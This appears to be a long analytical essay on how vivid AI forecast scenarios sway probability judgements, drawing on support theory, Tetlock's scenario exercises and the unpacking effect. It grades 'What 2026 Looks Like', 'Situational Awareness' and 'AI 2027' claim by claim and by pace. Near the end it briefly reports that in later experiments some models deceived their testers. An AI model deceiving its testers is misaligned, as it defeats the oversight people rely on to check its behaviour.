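The effect also appears in political forecasts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe earlier experiments in which students forecast terrorism. The separate probabilities students gave to attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by others added up, on average, to 2.4 times the probability students gave to terrorism as a whole.

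A vignette describes one future in detail and groups all the others under "something else happens". Support theory predicts that people will then give those other futures too little probability. Tversky and Kahneman similarly warned that using scenarios to estimate probabilities favours an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally likely outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Rapid progress to superintelligence makes a good story because each step leads to the next. AI progress might slow down because of a war, a shortage of chips, a new law or a technical obstacle, but none of these makes as convincing a story.

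### Imagining an outcome

Some psychologists asked people to imagine an outcome instead of reading about it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked one group to imagine Gerald Ford winning and another to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. In results he published in 1978, each group thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. Both groups could follow the same campaign, and imagining a victory gave them no evidence about the voters.

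Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, thought that event more likely to happen to them. To test whether imagining also affects behaviour, they told some householders in Arizona about the advantages of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those advantages. About 47% of those who imagined the advantages later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them.

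The election study resembles a vignette more closely than the cable study does, because householders can decide whether to subscribe to cable, whereas a reader can't decide when AGI arrives. But vignettes also influence decisions, such as which career to choose or which policy to support. Whether or not they intend to sell anything, a writer uses much the same technique as the cable company when they describe an ordinary reader's life in 2029.

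### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The experts in Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting had a task much more like writing vignettes. His book *Expert Political Judgment* divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are more willing to doubt themselves. The foxes were generally better forecasters, but Econlib (2006) points to a "fascinating exception" in a late chapter. There, Tetlock had his experts imagine a wider range of futures and write full stories about what could bring each one about, a method that scenario consultants claim reduces overconfidence.

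Experts imagined possible futures for Canada and for Japan, and judged how likely these were. Working through the scenarios made many different futures seem more plausible to them, but they didn't lower the probabilities of the alternatives enough, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. They also gave more probability to changes that never happened, which made their forecasts less accurate. Open-minded specialists were affected most, because they knew enough to imagine how each change could come about and took each possibility seriously. Hedgehogs, who relied on one theory, tended to dismiss any future that didn't fit it.

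A change that didn't happen wasn't necessarily unlikely. One of the imagined futures was the break-up of Canada, and in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point, so an expert could reasonably have given separation a substantial chance. But if an expert's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%, that is a mistake whatever happens later, which makes it the more convincing part of Tetlock's result.

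Like those specialists, people who write AI vignettes are often well informed and interested in unusual possibilities, so a scenario workshop may attract the kind of person that scenario exercises mislead most. A group that ends its session by giving each member's story a probability should therefore check the total before anyone uses the numbers.

### When imagining alternatives helps

Despite Tetlock's result, people still have reason to imagine other futures, because the unpacking effect can also correct overconfidence when they unpack the alternatives to the outcome they favour. In another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half divided 100% probability between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus three more named diagnoses,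 including appendicitis.

The doctors gave gastroenteritis an average probability of 31% with the short list and 16% with the long list. In the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69%, compared with 50% for "none of the above" in the short list. Naming alternatives therefore took probability away from the first two diagnoses. The researchers recommend listing the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis to reduce overconfidence, and comparing possibilities at the same level of detail.

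Unlike the participants in Tetlock's exercises, these doctors had to make their answers add up to 100%, so when they gave more probability to appendicitis, they had to take it from something else. If people judge each scenario separately, imagining more of them can raise the total. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament trained participants both to think of new futures and to keep the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes from adding up to more than 100%.

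The long list may still have changed the doctors' answers too much, since adding more rare diseases would presumably have lowered their probability for gastroenteritis even further. Somebody choosing which AI futures to name can shift readers' probabilities in the same way. A reader given three detailed stories of disaster and one vague story of success will be biased towards disaster, even if their probabilities total exactly 100%.

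### Correcting the numbers

The simplest correction for a total above 100% is to divide each probability by the total. Suppose a reader judges four AI scenarios separately and gives them 40%, 50%, 45% and 25%, which makes 160%. The first becomes 40 / 160, or 25%, and the others become 31%, 28% and 16%. Another method subtracts the same amount from each, here 15 percentage points, which gives 25%, 35%, 30% and 10%. Both methods give 25% for the first scenario, but the last is 16% under one and 10% under the other, so a forecaster should rethink the individual figures when a decision depends on them.

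The forecaster needs to add a residual category, for outcomes that none of the scenarios describe, before rescaling. Otherwise the calculation will divide that category's probability among the written scenarios. Rescaling also assumes that each figure was too high by the same proportion. If one scenario got a vivid ten-page story and the others got a paragraph each, its figure is probably the most inflated, and dividing by the total will only partly correct that.

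Mandel and colleagues measured how much this kind of correction can help. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, a made-up case about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's size, how common 12 characteristics (such as speaking a certain language) were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. From this, the researchers could calculate the correct probability that he belonged to each tribe and compare it with the analysts' answers.

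Half the analysts had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies recommend to protect against bias. The analyst makes a table of hypotheses and evidence, scores how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The technique ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis and doesn't require analysts to consider how common each tribe is. Analysts who used it were slightly less accurate than those who didn't, and both groups showed the unpacking effect.

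The researchers then made each analyst's probabilities add up to 1 and averaged them across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%. Some of that reduction came from averaging, which cancels out individual mistakes, rather than from making the probabilities coherent. The correct answer also followed from the numbers in the question. People forecasting AI have no such numbers, and averaging won't remove a mistaken assumption they all share. We should therefore expect a smaller reduction for forecasts about AI.

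*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* found that making judgements coherent always improved their accuracy, both for real forecasts and for events whose probabilities were known. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that also giving extra weight to people whose original answers were more coherent can help, but sometimes makes the average less accurate. This isn't surprising, because someone can be perfectly coherent and still badly wrong, for example by giving "AGI before 2030" 95% and "no AGI before 2030" 5%.

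It is better to prevent the mistake than to correct it, and small changes to a question can make a large difference. In one version of the heart-attack problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second figure was higher than the first for 65% of students. The researchers then changed the question:

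| Form of the question | Share who made the mistake |
|---|---|
| Percentages of the men surveyed | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with an estimate of those over 55 first | 11% |

Someone judging a vignette can use the same form. They imagine 100 futures consistent with what they know today and estimate in how many of them AI does most of the research at a leading company by 2030. They then estimate in how many of those the government takes control of the company, and in how many of those it does so after a theft. This shows that each group of futures is part of the one before, so its number can't be larger. The numbers are still guesses, though, and the experiments on Linda show that frequencies don't always help.

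Readers can also write down their probability for the story's main outcome before they start. If the figure has changed when they finish, they can look for a specific fact or argument that justifies the change. For example, they may not have considered that a stolen model could trigger a government takeover. Being able to picture the outcome doesn't justify the change, since the people who imagined Carter's victory could have given the same reason.

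### What this means for AI 2027

Gary Marcus, the sceptic whom the AI Futures Project thanked as a reviewer, made a related criticism of the finished story. He argued that the story as a whole is very unlikely because it depends on a long series of uncertain events, and that telling it like a thriller hides this from the reader. Kokotajlo accepts the first point. The ending could still be more likely than the full series of events, because other routes could lead to it.

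The objection about the thriller is harder to answer. Kokotajlo's defence is that the story was a best guess and not a lesson. This difference between truth-seeking and advocacy matters because an advocate could choose only the events that support a conclusion, and readers couldn't correct for the omissions. But the effects in these experiments come from a story's causes, motives and details, and an honest best guess can have as many of these as propaganda does.

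"AI 2027" did not necessarily make its readers overconfident. Many of them had probably never thought seriously about AI speeding up AI research. If someone's probability for such a speed-up was far too low, a vivid story might have moved it closer to the right figure. Stories also don't always have the effect this research predicts. Kokotajlo's own median moved later while he was writing "AI 2027", and many sceptical readers of his 2021 essay apparently accepted its events but not his timeline.

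Evidence about the effect of "AI 2027" on readers consists mostly of anecdotes about who read it and what they said. There appears to be no published experiment on whether reading an AI vignette changes people's forecasts, let alone whether it makes them more accurate. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. It would need new stories, because many people interested in AI already know "AI 2027", and it could randomly assign participants to one of five groups:

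1. People who read an article on an unrelated subject.
2. People who read a vignette in which AI progresses quickly.
3. People who read the same events and arguments as a plain list, without characters or scenes.
4. People who read an equally long and vivid vignette in which progress is slow.
5. People who read both vignettes, half of them starting with the slow one.

Everyone would then estimate the probability of AGI, under a stated definition, arriving in given periods. In each group, half the participants would judge all the periods together and half would judge only one, to show whether a story inflates the total across periods. Everyone would also answer perhaps 20 questions that events will settle within a year, about test scores, company revenues, new laws and similar matters. The researchers would ask the same questions again a month later, since an effect that fades within days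 matters less for decisions about careers or policy.

If individual answers typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points, an experiment with 400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference between two groups. A study of 2,000 people, enough for five groups of that size, could therefore detect any effect large enough to matter much. It should include some professional forecasters and policy staff, because the general public may react differently.

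Comparing the second and third groups would show what the storytelling adds to the information. If the two groups give the same forecasts, vignettes persuade people mainly through their content, and most of the worry about vividness is misplaced. If the second group gives much higher probabilities to fast progress, the Brier scores on the 20 questions would help to show whether the story made people more accurate or only more confident. A single year's results could favour the fast story by chance, so the researchers would need to repeat the test in later years. The fifth group would test a remedy. If people who read both stories forecast as accurately as people who read the list, a writer could keep the advantages of a vivid story by also publishing an equally detailed one in which events go the other way.

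## Grading claim by claim: What 2026 Looks Like

The simplest test of a vignette is to wait until its dates have passed and compare it with what happened. *What 2026 looks like* suits this test better than most because it gives a year for nearly every claim, and the last of those years is almost over. Its reputation is very high. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", and then listed some exceptions. People who have gone through the text in detail rate it well, but not as highly as Alexander does.

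### How to grade a vignette

1. Copy out every claim word for word, including claims that something won't happen.
2. Split any sentence whose parts could turn out differently.
3. Write down the grading rule before looking anything up.
4. Mark each claim right, partly right or wrong, give the evidence, and set aside claims too vague to settle.
5. Rate how surprising each claim was when the author wrote it.
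6. Ask a second person, with no stake in the result, to grade the same list.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its score a lot. In the essay's 2023 entry, the biggest AI models have about half a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use a significant share of Nvidia's chips. If three of these are true and one is false, the sentence is only partly right when graded as a single claim but 75% right when graded as four.

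The grading rule has to be set before the grader sees the results, because many claims have two reasonable readings and the grader could otherwise pick whichever favors the author. In the 2024 entry, for example, the United States and China are in a "full-on chip battle" with export controls. The real controls began in late 2022 and were still in force in 2024, so the claim is literally right. Read as a prediction of when the controls would start, it is well over a year late.

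The surprise rating stops a writer from earning a high score with safe claims. It should rely on documents from the time, because once something has happened, it's easy to believe everyone expected it.

### The 2025 evaluation

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) applied much of this procedure to the claims about 2022 to 2024. He gave each claim 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong.

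| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Total | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

(The totals here are the sums of the rows. The post prints 8 partly right and 6 wrong. It also gives an average of 1.43 points per claim, but the rows give 1.34.)

The share of fully correct claims fell each year. Spicer expected this, since Kokotajlo built each year on the one before and wasn't trying to make separate predictions. But there were few claims, so even if those about 2022 and 2024 were equally likely to come true, 2022 would come out ahead by at least this much about one time in nine by chance.

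Spicer also rated each claim's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a claim with no trend behind it. Every wrong claim had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo was plainly wrong only where he went beyond expert consensus. Spicer then multiplied each claim's points by its difficulty and got an average of 3.37 out of a possible 10. This measure rewards bold guessing, because a writer who makes claims of difficulty 5 and is right 30% of the time averages 3 per claim, while one who states only what everyone knows, and is always right, averages 2.

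Two of the claims that most impressed Spicer were about 2024, and both show how much a claim's grade depends on the grader. One was that companies would train nothing substantially bigger than the models of 2023. When Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo in 2026, she listed this among the things that didn't happen, because companies had trained some bigger models. The other was that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Spicer first compared this with a model that used less than a tenth as many, then switched to Grok-2, which used 3 × 10²⁵, after a commenter suggested it. But the forecast was about the largest run, so Grok-2 is the right comparison only if no other run was larger.

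Spicer spent about an hour on the grading, or less than two minutes per claim, and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several grades after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on "AI 2027" at the time and didn't review every claim carefully. The grades may still be fair, but they need a second, independent grader.

### Using AI as the grader

Spicer also tested whether OpenAI's o3-mini model could do the same work. It extracted 29 claims, of which he judged 23 valid, compared with the 33 he had found himself. It also found two that he had missed, which may explain why the printed totals in his table add up to 33 but the rows add up to 35. The model sometimes merged separate claims, and it invented a date of 2030 for one claim and then graded it anyway.

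Spicer used the model to grade only the claims about 2022 and 2023, because it had no web search and its training data ended in October 2023. Its grades differed from his by an average of 0.75 points on the two-point scale. Giving every claim for those years full marks would have produced a smaller average difference of 0.47 points.

Another small trial went better. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI models to pick out and score predictions in a newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Human graders had already done the same. Ten predictions appeared in both sets, and the models gave seven of them the same score as the humans had.

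Newer AI graders do much better on precise questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and later settle them by searching the web. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the answers, spending 13 minutes on each, and found four errors.

This success doesn't carry over directly to vignettes. The system had thrown out nearly nine in ten of the questions it first wrote, because they were ambiguous, weak, hard to settle or duplicates. It would have thrown out a sentence such as "The hype is building" too. The main model also never judged a question impossible to settle, although the expert thought three of the 100 were, and a grader of vignettes has to make that judgement often. It makes sense for a person to turn each sentence into a precise claim and for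 AI to collect the evidence.

### Kokotajlo's own review

Kokotajlo's review with Collier covers the whole essay, including the years Spicer left out. They counted these among its successes:

- **Revenue.** The essay has AI companies earning back their training costs within about a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $2 billion by the end of 2023, and training its models cost upwards of $100 million.
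- **Export controls.** Kokotajlo foresaw the American restrictions on chips for China, though he placed them too late.
- **Longer-running systems.** In the 2025 entry, developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before they answer. Kokotajlo also described "bureaucracies" of AI programs that call on one another, much like today's systems of AI agents.
- **Assistants.** AI assistants became useful for serious work around 2026, as the essay has it.

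Kokotajlo said he had extrapolated the growth of AI models and asked himself what the obvious next step would be. He thought he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". If so, the essay is better evidence that he can predict the order of technical advances than that he can predict when they will happen.

The largest miss was propaganda. In the essay, companies and political campaigns use AI to push people's opinions in chosen directions, and by 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship. American conservatives have their own email, social network and payment system. In reality, Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo suspects he was extrapolating from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be taking the left's side. Later they did this less, and some supported Donald Trump. He noted that hidden propaganda would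 be hard to detect, so the effect might be as large as he predicted, but he thought he was probably wrong. "Probably wrong" is the right grade for now, because a prediction shouldn't get credit for being hard to disprove.

He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need. Spicer found seven new factories that had opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. Kokotajlo thought he had overestimated how fast factories would open, but said his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge". Predicting a number of factories, or a price for a particular chip, would have made the claim possible to grade.

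"What 2026 Looks Like" correctly predicted that developers would produce AI agents, but it was wrong about how. It predicted that they would train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal. Developers mostly used mathematics, programming and web research problems. An AI called Cicero did play Diplomacy well, but it did so in 2022 rather than the predicted 2025, and its human opponents didn't know it was an AI.

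These misses also show the limits of counting claims. The essay's split internet, conservative network and deadlocked governments all follow from AI propaganda, so a grader could record one miss or several. The successes are linked too, so the 35 claims amount to far fewer than 35 independent tests. Counting also leaves out developments the essay makes no claim about, such as technology companies' retreat from politics, which may explain the essay's biggest failure.

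### The 2026 claims so far

Many of the essay's claims about 2026 can already be checked. In the essay, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. Kokotajlo told Collier that the real number is in the billions. The essay also describes the stock market as "going crazy" over AI companies. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion by May 2026. The essay's AI companions play video games with their users, which Kokotajlo now thinks would cost too much to run and bring in too little money. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the children's game Pokémon Red only in May, after about 112,000 steps.

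The table gives provisional grades for ten claims as of early October 2026. A claim counts as partly right if the main event happened but an important detail was wrong.

| Claim about 2026 | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants do serious economic work | Right | Businesses pay for them, especially for programming |
| Hundreds of millions talk regularly to chatbots | Right | The number is higher still |
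| Investors are wildly excited about AI | Right | Chip companies have reached record values |
| A new chip shortage begins | Partly right | There is a shortage, but the old one never ended |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings and desires | Partly right | Companies have chosen different approaches |
| Assistants come from training on games | Wrong | Developers mostly used other tasks |
| AI companions play video games with users | Wrong | This hasn't become a common product |
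| The internet splits into four territories | Wrong | People still mix on the large platforms |
| Everything people dreamed of doing with GPT-3 now works | Too vague | Nobody listed the dreams |
| AI hasn't sped up world economic growth | Open | Full-year figures will come in 2027 |

Three of the eight graded claims are fully right, a slightly smaller share than for 2024. These are only some of the essay's claims about 2026, and a different selection could give a different share.

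### Accuracy without calibration

All these grades measure accuracy, or how much of the story came true. They can't measure calibration, because Kokotajlo didn't give the claims probabilities. To see the difference, suppose he had given all 35 claims in Spicer's evaluation the same probability. If partly right counts as wrong, 19 came true and 16 did not. At 90% for every claim, his average Brier score would have been

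(19 × 0.02 + 16 × 1.62) / 35 = 0.75

and at 60% it would have been

(19 × 0.32 + 16 × 0.72) / 35 = 0.50

The story and the events are the same in both cases, and only the writer's unstated confidence differs. Assigning 50% to every claim also scores 0.50, so the writer at 60% does no better than someone who knows nothing, and the writer at 90% does much worse.

The result also depends on how the nine partly right claims are graded. If they count as right, 28 of the 35 claims came true, and the writer at 90% scores better (0.34) than the writer at 60% (0.40). This is another reason to settle the grading rule in advance.

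A real forecaster would give different claims different probabilities. If Kokotajlo had given 80% to the 19 claims that came true and 40% to the other 16, he would have scored 0.19. Separate probabilities would have helped readers far more than one figure for the whole essay, by showing them which parts to rely on. Even without numbers, he could have marked the passages he already thought implausible in 2021.

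Spicer considers Brier scores inappropriate for texts like these. He is right that nobody should assign one to Kokotajlo, who didn't attach probabilities to his claims. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, and in 2026 he said it had stayed closer to the story than he expected. If anything, this suggests he was underconfident, though his memory of what he expected may have changed in five years.

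*Hurtling through 2026* shows how little a writer has to add to make a scenario gradable. For each of five kinds of task, it names an easier one that it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one that it gives about a 20% chance. If the author is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten forecasts are too few to measure calibration well, but a vignette writer who did this every year would soon have enough.

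### The forecasts nobody remembers

The essay is famous because it did well, and probably nobody would have graded it if it had done badly, so its record may be partly luck. Suppose 20 equally skilled people each write a vignette with 35 claims, and every claim has a 40% chance of coming true. The average writer gets 14 right. Any particular writer has only a 6% chance of matching or beating Kokotajlo's 19, but there is about a 72% chance that at least one of the 20 will. Readers would then credit that writer with unusual insight.

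With four writers instead of 20, the chance falls to 22%, so the number of people who tried matters. That number was probably small. By October 2021, AI Impacts had run only two small vignette workshops. Its *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) includes some of the results, mostly drafts, alongside mainstream entertainment. Nobody appears to have published grades for the other workshop vignettes. Paul Christiano's stories of AI disaster can't be used for comparison because they are undated. Grading every dated vignette in the collection would be the best way to find out how unusual Kokotajlo's record is.

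Until someone does that, less famous forecasts give a rough idea. In 2022 another writer published a dated timeline for 2022 to 2025. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), the writer admitted to having "certainly failed a lot" but was pleasantly surprised by how much was at least roughly right. *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts from many people, including some very wrong ones. One person expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score it lists is about 37%. Another expected a small model that learns continuously to match GPT-4 within six months, which also didn't happen.

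State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a more useful record because it grades all its own forecasts. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 (48%) were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Results vary a lot from year to year. In the report's list of verdicts, only two of the ten forecasts from 2025 were right, and five were partly right. Kokotajlo's 54% is slightly better, and he was forecasting up to three years ahead, not one. But the report's forecasts are meant to be falsifiable, and some of his claims were much easier to satisfy. He therefore looks at least as accurate as people who forecast AI every year, though the comparison doesn't show that he is far better.

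People disagree about futurists' track records even when the futurists weren't selected for being right. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes how Holden Karnofsky had the firm Arb Research grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they clearly weren't famous just for being right. Asimov averaged 0.82 points on the scale that Spicer later borrowed, for predictions made an average of 36 years ahead. Karnofsky thought the record of such futurists was fine, but Dan Luu examined past predictions in detail and concluded that it was quite bad, according to *Linkpost Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

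### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Another famous forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", is old enough for a first grading. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay in June 2024. It predicts AGI by 2027 and an American government project to build it. The essay is more an argument than a vignette, but Aschenbrenner has said he often tries to "tell the modal story" to be concrete.

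*How did Leopold do* (2026) graded the essay in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* used evidence up to May. Together they give roughly this scorecard:

| Claim | Result after about two years |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI infrastructure soars | Ahead of his forecast |
| Models improve by working longer on each problem | Right |
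| Electric power limits American data centres | Right |
| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Behind in March, at $60 billion or less |
| Open-source models fall far behind | Wrong |
| Democracies form an AI alliance | Hasn't happened |
| The US tightens controls on chip exports | It loosened them |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| AGI arrives by 2027 | Open |

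A commenter under *How did Leopold do* keeps a running scorecard with a similar tally: three claims on track, one wrong and two open. Other commenters disputed the grades. One noted that the first version had neglected the arms race between the United States and China, which is central to the essay, and its author added a section on it. Readers also disagreed about whether such a race was happening. Listing all the claims before grading them would have prevented the omission, but readers would still have disagreed about the race.

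*How did Leopold do* also graded the revenue claim about three months before it was due. A commenter thought being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially before April. The author agreed that the rating seemed a bit harsh and changed the wording. A grader can avoid this by leaving a claim open until its date has passed.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that dated stories work well for steady processes, such as growth in computing power, and badly for elections and alliances. Similarly, the technical claims in Kokotajlo's essay seemed more accurate to Spicer than its claims about society. This gives readers some reason to trust the technical parts of a vignette more than the political ones, but there are exceptions. Kokotajlo foresaw export controls, a political development, but misjudged chip factories, a technical matter. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the Aschenbrenner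 claim that has probably aged worst is also technical. He expected AI systems to learn more or less what their developers intended, but in later experiments some models deceived their testers.

### Kokotajlo's challenge

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo challenged critics to show an equally detailed and more accurate vignette from 2021, and promised to "bow deeply in respect" to any who did. No one seems to have shown one. This counts in his favour, but it may just mean that few people tried. Searching old drafts now for one that beats his would repeat the selection problem, because it would again mean picking a winner after the event. It would be fairer to choose the writers before checking their accuracy, and then grade all of them.

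Someone who wants to act on a vignette also needs to know how often claims like these come true. A writer can do better than the few others who wrote in 2021 and still be wrong about half the time.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should increase her trust in "AI 2027". He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." "AI 2027" looks fewer years ahead than his 2021 essay but covers more technological change. The 2021 essay went from AI that predicts text to AI that produces it, then to AI that reasons in steps, and finally to agents. "AI 2027" adds large teams of agents, AI that keeps learning after its release, new designs and an intelligence explosion. His earlier record doesn't test whether he can forecast an intelligence explosion. But "AI 2027" was famous before most of its dates arrived, so its grade will be much less biased by people's tendency to pick out forecasts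 that have already come true.

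## Grading by pace: AI 2027

Marking claims right or wrong treats an event that comes three months late like one that never comes. Kokotajlo's team wanted to tell these cases apart, so it grades "AI 2027" by how fast events are moving along the path in the story. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published its grades for 2025 and described the method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
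2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the account or heading somewhere else. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the account.
4. Move the later forecasts forward or back to match.

The result is a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the vignette predicted. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving at half the predicted speed. The project's overall multiplier for 2025 was about 0.65.

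### Working out a multiplier by hand

OpenAI's valuation makes a simple example. The company was worth $300 billion when the team published "AI 2027" at the start of April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October. The multiplier is

pace = time taken in the story / time taken in reality

From the start of April, it is 2.5 months to the middle of June and 6.5 months to the middle of October, so the pace is 2.5 / 6.5, or 0.38. But both dates are given only to the month, and so soon after publication, a few weeks make a large difference to the pace. Using the end of June and the start of October gives 0.5, and using the start of June and the end of October gives 0.29. Lifland put the project's own figure at 0.44 in the comments on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI.

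The same method works when the grader knows a level but not a date. In the story, the leading company's annualized revenue roughly triples, from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion at the end of 2026. OpenAI's actual figure at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion. Growing from $18 billion to $20 billion at the story's rate takes about a month, so OpenAI had covered ten months of the story in nine months, a pace of about 1.1.

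To shift the later dates, the project divides the time since publication by the pace:

new date = 2025.25 + (date in the story − 2025.25) / pace

Here 2025.25 is the start of April 2025. The project treats the story as having AI take over all programming at the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. These are the shifted dates:

| Pace | AI does all the programming | Superintelligence |
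|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.6 | March 2028 | November 2029 |

In February, the project thought even the dates implied by a pace of 0.65 were slightly too early, because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After allowing for this, it put automated programming in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030.

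### The grades for 2025

| Quantity | In the story | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | About 1.1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
| Uplift in AI research | Rises during 2025 | Ends 2025 near the level the team had assumed for April | 0.17 |
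| 80% time horizon | Depends on the curve | Depends on the curve | 1.04 or 0.66 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software problems. The best score was 72% when the story began, and it rose by 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted 13-point gain. This calculation excludes the 80.2% that Claude Sonnet 4 had already scored when its developer let it make several attempts at each problem and choose among them. Counting that score would raise the figure from 19% to 63%. People who answered a survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were also too optimistic. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%.

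Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. An AI that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, just below the prediction.

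The forecast for a second benchmark was more accurate. In a footnote to the story, the team predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* doubted that OpenAI's new agent had reached this in mid-2025. But *Checking in on AI-2027*, written by someone outside the team, took August as the deadline and found a score of 62% on 29 September and 70% on 3 October. That is a pace of about 0.8.

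Uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, got the worst grade. *Second Thoughts* argued that this grade was also the most important, because the second half of the story depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had risen about as steeply as he expected, but from a lower starting point. The team had overestimated uplift in early 2025, partly because METR had not yet published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

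A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a story has uplift rising steadily from 1.10 to 1.40 over a year, and the writer later estimates that it actually started at 1.00 and reached 1.15 after nine months. The story reaches 1.15 after two months, so the pace is 2/9, or 0.22. But uplift rose by 0.15 in those nine months, and the story has it rising by 0.225, so it grew at 0.67 of the predicted speed. The 0.22 is the right figure for judging whether the story's levels are on schedule, and the 0.67 is right for judging how quickly AI is becoming more useful. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so the 0.17 is a ratio of two guesses.

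The first time-horizon figure compares progress with the April 2025 model, and the second compares it with the faulty published curve. The project thinks its newer model would have given a figure between the two.

Computing power mostly grew on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The project's best guess is that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but companies keep these figures secret and the project is very unsure.

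### From separate grades to 0.65

The project graded 15 predictions, grouped them into categories and combined the category results, which gave an overall pace of between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The direct average is higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which gets 47% of the weight. It would get 20% if there were five equally weighted categories.

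The project prefers to weight by category because it is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, but the choice of weighting affects the forecast a lot. AI takes over programming in May 2027 at a pace of 0.84 and in April 2028 at a pace of 0.58.

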